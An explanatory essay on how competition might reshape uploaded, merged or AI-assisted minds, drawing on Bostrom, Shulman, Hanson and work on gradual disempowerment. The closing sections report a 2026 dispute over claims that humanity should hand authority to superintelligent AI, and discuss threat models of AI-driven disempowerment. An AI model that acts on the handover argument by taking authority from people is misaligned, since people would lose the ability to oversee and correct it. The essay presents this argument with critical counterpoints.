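
Suppose the engineer stops after four implants and keeps the values she wanted to keep. A colleague with all ten does the same work faster, so their employer promotes the colleague and hires more people with all ten. The engineer's goals haven't changed, but within a few years hardly anyone at the firm shares them. Once there are many augmented minds, which kinds become common depends partly on which ones win jobs, money and computing power, and this can happen without any single mind choosing the result.

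In *Technology will destroy human nature*, the researcher Kaj Sotala illustrates how far such a process can go. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to build a protein coat, so the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 bases had shrunk to 220. Spiegelman supplied the dishes, but competition between the strands selected the short one. Sotala fears that people who can edit their own minds will likewise shed whatever doesn't help them compete. One reader replied that human development has so far gone in the opposite direction.

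### Selling off a mind piece by piece

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asks where competition could lead once minds are software. In his first scenario, some people upload themselves and make many copies. Researchers gradually learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and spread. An upload has little reason to maintain her own arithmetic module when she can rent a better one for the few minutes she needs it. She rents another to put her thoughts into words. Eventually she rents an executive module, which reads her goals and manages her money and personal life to fulfil them.

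Some uploads prefer to go on thinking for themselves, which Bostrom compares to knitting your own cardigans. These uploads are less efficient, so they can afford fewer copies. Suppose the uploads who rent their thinking instead start as one in a thousand and leave 1% more copies than the others in each generation. They would make up half the population after about 694 generations. That would take some 17,000 years at the pace of human generations, but less than two years if uploads copied themselves once a day.

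The result may be a society far richer and more intricate than ours, with nobody in it to benefit. Bostrom worries that the surviving bundles of modules might not be conscious. They could be more like companies, which can be complex and productive, but which people close without guilt when they no longer serve anyone. He doesn't object to machines replacing flesh, since he thinks what a mind runs on makes no fundamental moral difference.

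At first the upload chooses the modules, and they serve her goals. The executive module then chooses them, but still works from her goals, just as the engineer's program worked from the engineer's ordering of the brackets. Once executive modules deal mainly with one another, the market determines which bundles last, according to how many copies each can pay for. Selection then acts on modules or bundles, and the outcome need not match anybody's goals.

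All this assumes that minds can trade their functions separately. Bostrom points out that a mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the executive module. The most efficient bundle could then be about the size of a human mind. He also mentions the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist when people could buy every task on the market. Coase answered that using the market has its own costs. A mind might keep its functions together for the same reason. But Bostrom sees no strong grounds for confidence in this. Minds like ours may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy a part at will or send it rapidly to another brain.

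Outsourcing does not by itself make anyone less conscious either. People who use calculators still have experiences. Consciousness would disappear only if something that used fewer resources could replace whatever produces it, and nobody knows whether anything could.

### Minds that do nothing but work

In Bostrom's second scenario, everyone stays conscious but life gets much worse. People enjoy jokes, music, sport and friendship partly because these tastes helped their ancestors reproduce. Among uploads, the most successful mind might be one that works nonstop on tasks "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

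Bostrom attributes the past two centuries of rising incomes, an apparent counterexample, to two conditions that may not last. Human children take over a decade to mature, and most people want fewer of them than they could have, so the economy has grown faster than the population. But an upload's copy is an adult from the start, so a population of uploads could double within days, and average income would fall until further copying became unaffordable. Any government that guaranteed every copy an income would soon go bankrupt.

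Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive as ways of showing off, as the peacock's tail has. Many displays in nature attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need. Professional lenders already judge borrowers by their bank statements rather than their wristwatches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would have even less use for display. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, as when chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

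A value that takes few resources to keep might survive anyway. An upload who loves music could work as hard as her rivals for a thousand years and listen afterwards, and storing her love of music would take little memory. Competition would eliminate it only if even this small use of memory mattered or if the need to compete never ended. But small disadvantages add up over many generations of copying, so she can't be sure of keeping it.

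Bostrom claims only that both scenarios are possible and that we have no strong reason to assume evolution will avoid them. He argues that past progress is weak evidence against them, because observers exist only where evolution has progressed far enough to produce them. If life died out early on 999 planets in a thousand, everyone who wondered about the question would live on the remaining one.

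Bostrom also distinguishes two ways of losing the competition. Uploads who enjoy life might run out of resources and die out. Or they might survive without falling in number, while harder workers took over nearly all the resources that nobody yet owned. He considers this second outcome a disaster too, because those resources could have supported better lives. Someone who cares mainly about people who already exist might find it tolerable.

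### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom thinks preventing ruthless workers from arising wouldn't be enough, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure, and new combinations of modules could unexpectedly produce more such minds. He would rather change which minds succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their own functions. This would retarget selection. Competition would still select whatever spreads best, and just as effectively, but different minds would spread.

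No country could keep this up alone, because rivals without the tax would outgrow it. Bostrom therefore argues that if evolution is heading for one of these scenarios, only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could prevent it. The singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an alliance, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that secured its own enforcement. It would set the criterion for selection, but competition would still do most of the selecting.

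Bostrom acknowledges that this remedy could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Sotala expects any attempt to create a singleton to fail. A singleton may also be unnecessary. Countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without forming a world government, and they might reach a similar agreement to keep humane minds in existence if it required little sacrifice. Rules about minds would be harder to enforce, though, because inspectors would have to examine and understand private software rather than measure chemicals in the air.

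### Clans that accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers uploads who cooperate with their own copies. An uploaded lawyer, for example, could save her state at nine in the morning, when she is rested and alert. Whenever a short job arrived, a fresh copy would start from that saved state, do the job and be deleted. Every hour of work would then be one of her best hours, and Shulman thinks this might make her several times as productive at tasks that take less than an hour. The arrangement requires enormous numbers of copies to accept deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of copies who will sacrifice themselves for common aims.

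The copies' beliefs about survival matter more here than whether a later copy is really the same person. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone would survive if a machine destroyed her body and built an identical one elsewhere. A copy with this view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Others might believe that deletion would kill them but accept it for a cause, as some soldiers accept death.

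Only a few people would need to feel this way, because competition could displace those who don't. Shulman follows Hanson's economics, in which companies make more copies until the wage falls to the cost of running one. Suppose hardware rents for $1 an hour, and an ordinary upload produces $1 of work in that time. If a clan's members each produce $1.10, the clan can offer $1.05 for the hardware and still profit, while the ordinary upload can no longer afford to run.

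Deletion would also keep a clan's goals fixed. A clan could replace each member every evening with a copy saved that morning, which would prevent the kind of drift in values that the engineer underwent with each implant. Its members would share motives that the clan had tested thoroughly, so they could trust one another without contracts. They could staff an entire army or police force, or form joint inspection teams with a rival clan to enforce a treaty. Shulman concludes that clans would make a singleton, good or bad, easier to create. Clans might also start wars that individuals would avoid. If an attack would kill 90% of the attacking side, a self-interested person would face a nine-in-ten chance of death, but a clan could replace the members it lost.

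The clan is the unit of optimisation here, and it also selects among its members. It can teach a million copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the others. The clan selects deliberately, unlike the market, which selects among clans without any purpose.

Shulman's account is a sketch, not a model based on measurements. A copy who agreed to be deleted might feel differently an hour later, and he relies on careful testing to find minds that wouldn't. Governments could ban the practice, but he expects a country that allowed it to gain a large economic lead, perhaps within weeks, and then put pressure on the others.

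### Hanson's economy of whole people

Robin Hanson has written about an economy of uploads since 1994, most fully in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), and he finds it much less bleak than Bostrom does. He too expects long hours and wages near subsistence. But each worker would be a copy of a human, with human friendships and a sense of humour, and employers would mostly copy people who were good at their jobs and willing to do them. Pleasant virtual surroundings would be cheap, and nobody would have to go hungry. Most people in history were poor, and Hanson doesn't conclude that their lives weren't worth living. Ordinary humans could no longer earn wages, but those with investments might do well. If the economy doubled every month and their savings kept pace, each dollar would grow to $4,096 in a year.

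In this economy the market selects whole people, and the selection could be extremely strong. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, suppose that the best worker in a profession is a tenth of a percent better than the second best and doesn't mind being copied. Every employer might then choose the best worker, who could end up with millions of times as many copies as the second best.

Hanson and Bostrom disagree largely because they make different assumptions about whether anyone can separate a mind into parts. Hanson assumes that engineers will learn to copy brains before they understand them, and so will be able to make only modest changes to the copies. If he is right, the workers stay recognisably human. But he expects this period to last perhaps only a year or two of calendar time, so Bostrom's scenarios could still follow it.

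The workers' contentment would also be weak evidence that their lives were good, since employers would have favoured minds that didn't complain. Humans living on their savings would need uploads, far more numerous and productive than they are, to respect their property, and Bostrom doubts that anyone could count on this.

### Minds that merge

The two halves of a human brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. Sotala and Valpola argue that if cutting these fibres can leave two minds in one head, linking two brains closely enough might turn two minds into one. They estimate this would take at least millions of connections, about a thousand times as many as an implant with 1,024 electrodes provides. They think an easier route may be an "exocortex", an artificial extension that would learn to work with its owner's brain over months or years and could then connect to other people's.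 Their proposal assumes that most of the cortex uses variations of one basic procedure, a claim neuroscientists have long debated.

An economist who merged with a physicist could notice connections between their subjects that neither would have known to ask about. This is also a reason to doubt Bostrom's first scenario, because nobody can rent knowledge they don't know they need. Merging would also make cooperation easier, because members of a group often leave the work to others when they have their own aims, and a merged mind has only one set.

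Many people would refuse to merge their minds with others, to protect their secrets or stay themselves. Others might merge and regret it, as two communists might if they then discovered that one was a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy might create a flawed mind to sabotage whoever merged with it. But if merged minds did better work, competition would favour people who didn't care about staying separate.

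Sotala and Valpola take this to an extreme, where minds share nearly all their memories and skills and differ only in what they ultimately want. The competing units would then be preferences, carried by minds. A mind devoted to Finland's economy could merge with one devoted to Sweden's, since the two aims rarely conflict. A mind that wanted only to replicate would have an advantage over one that also had to protect a particular landmark. An observer could still work out which goals an outcome served, but those goals might not belong to separate people.

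This extreme is possible only if minds can share knowledge without sharing values, which Sotala and Valpola list as an open question. If the economist learned everything a physicist knows and also came to care about what the physicist cares about as a result, their preferences would blend instead of competing.

### Delegation without uploads

Brain emulation is still a long way from making any of this possible. A 2008 roadmap that Shulman cites suggested emulating a human brain might be feasible by mid-century. In 2024, researchers published a wiring diagram of a fruit fly's entire brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and a simplified simulation built from it correctly predicted some of the neurons involved in feeding. In 2025, another team published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the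 fly's. A wiring diagram also doesn't fully show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning.

AI has advanced much faster than uploading, and the argument about competition works without uploads. A firm can already pay an AI company for calculation, writing and some of its management. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues warned that this could lead to "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose their influence without any AI seizing power. Jedlička summarises how they think this would happen in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). AI replaces workers and then economic decision-makers, AI-generated material transforms culture, and the state needs little participation from its citizens to run efficiently. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and eventually people can't reverse the process.

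Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with machines working alone. If such a team is more productive than unaided people, the values its work reflects could spread through the economy even if its human members don't hold them.

Jedlička objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, when in reality people notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. Jedlička borrows an image from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. The expectation of superhuman AI might itself set off serious conflict before the technology arrives. There are already signs of resistance, such as a survey cited in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre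 in their community. But a town that refuses a data centre may only send it to the next town, which is the weakness Bostrom saw in local remedies.

*preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises another objection by questioning whether society was organised around human flourishing even before AI. If it wasn't, AI may be speeding up a decline that began long ago.

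### The argument of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Mills wrote that supporters of this view compare it to the case for self-driving cars, arguing that if AI demonstrably makes better decisions than people, refusing to hand over authority would be irrational or even unethical. Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who had previously said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that in many other cases people should stay in charge even if they decided worse. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also defended human agency.

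Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he would not hand over governing, but thought more automation was often desirable in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Castro reports that Axios stood by its report, and suggests that the leaders may disagree less in practice than their language implies.

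In a Harvard lecture that he adapted into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already criticised the expectation that machines will take over from people as the main force in society. The essay gives his own views, not necessarily his employer's. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share this expectation because the takeover seems inevitable to them, not because they agree it is good. Such a belief could help make itself true. Jedlička gives the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, a company that thinks a handover is inevitable has little reason to hold back while its rivals go ahead.

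Amodei's distinction is much like the one between setting a goal and choosing the means. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. But the uploads in Bostrom's first scenario delegated one task after another to modules, including managing their lives, without ever agreeing to let the modules govern them.

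Whether people can take a task back may therefore matter more than whether the task counts as governing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. A hospital that lets an AI choose treatments can take the task back as long as it still employs doctors who could do it. But keeping those doctors' skills up costs money, and a hospital that competes on price has a reason to dismiss them.
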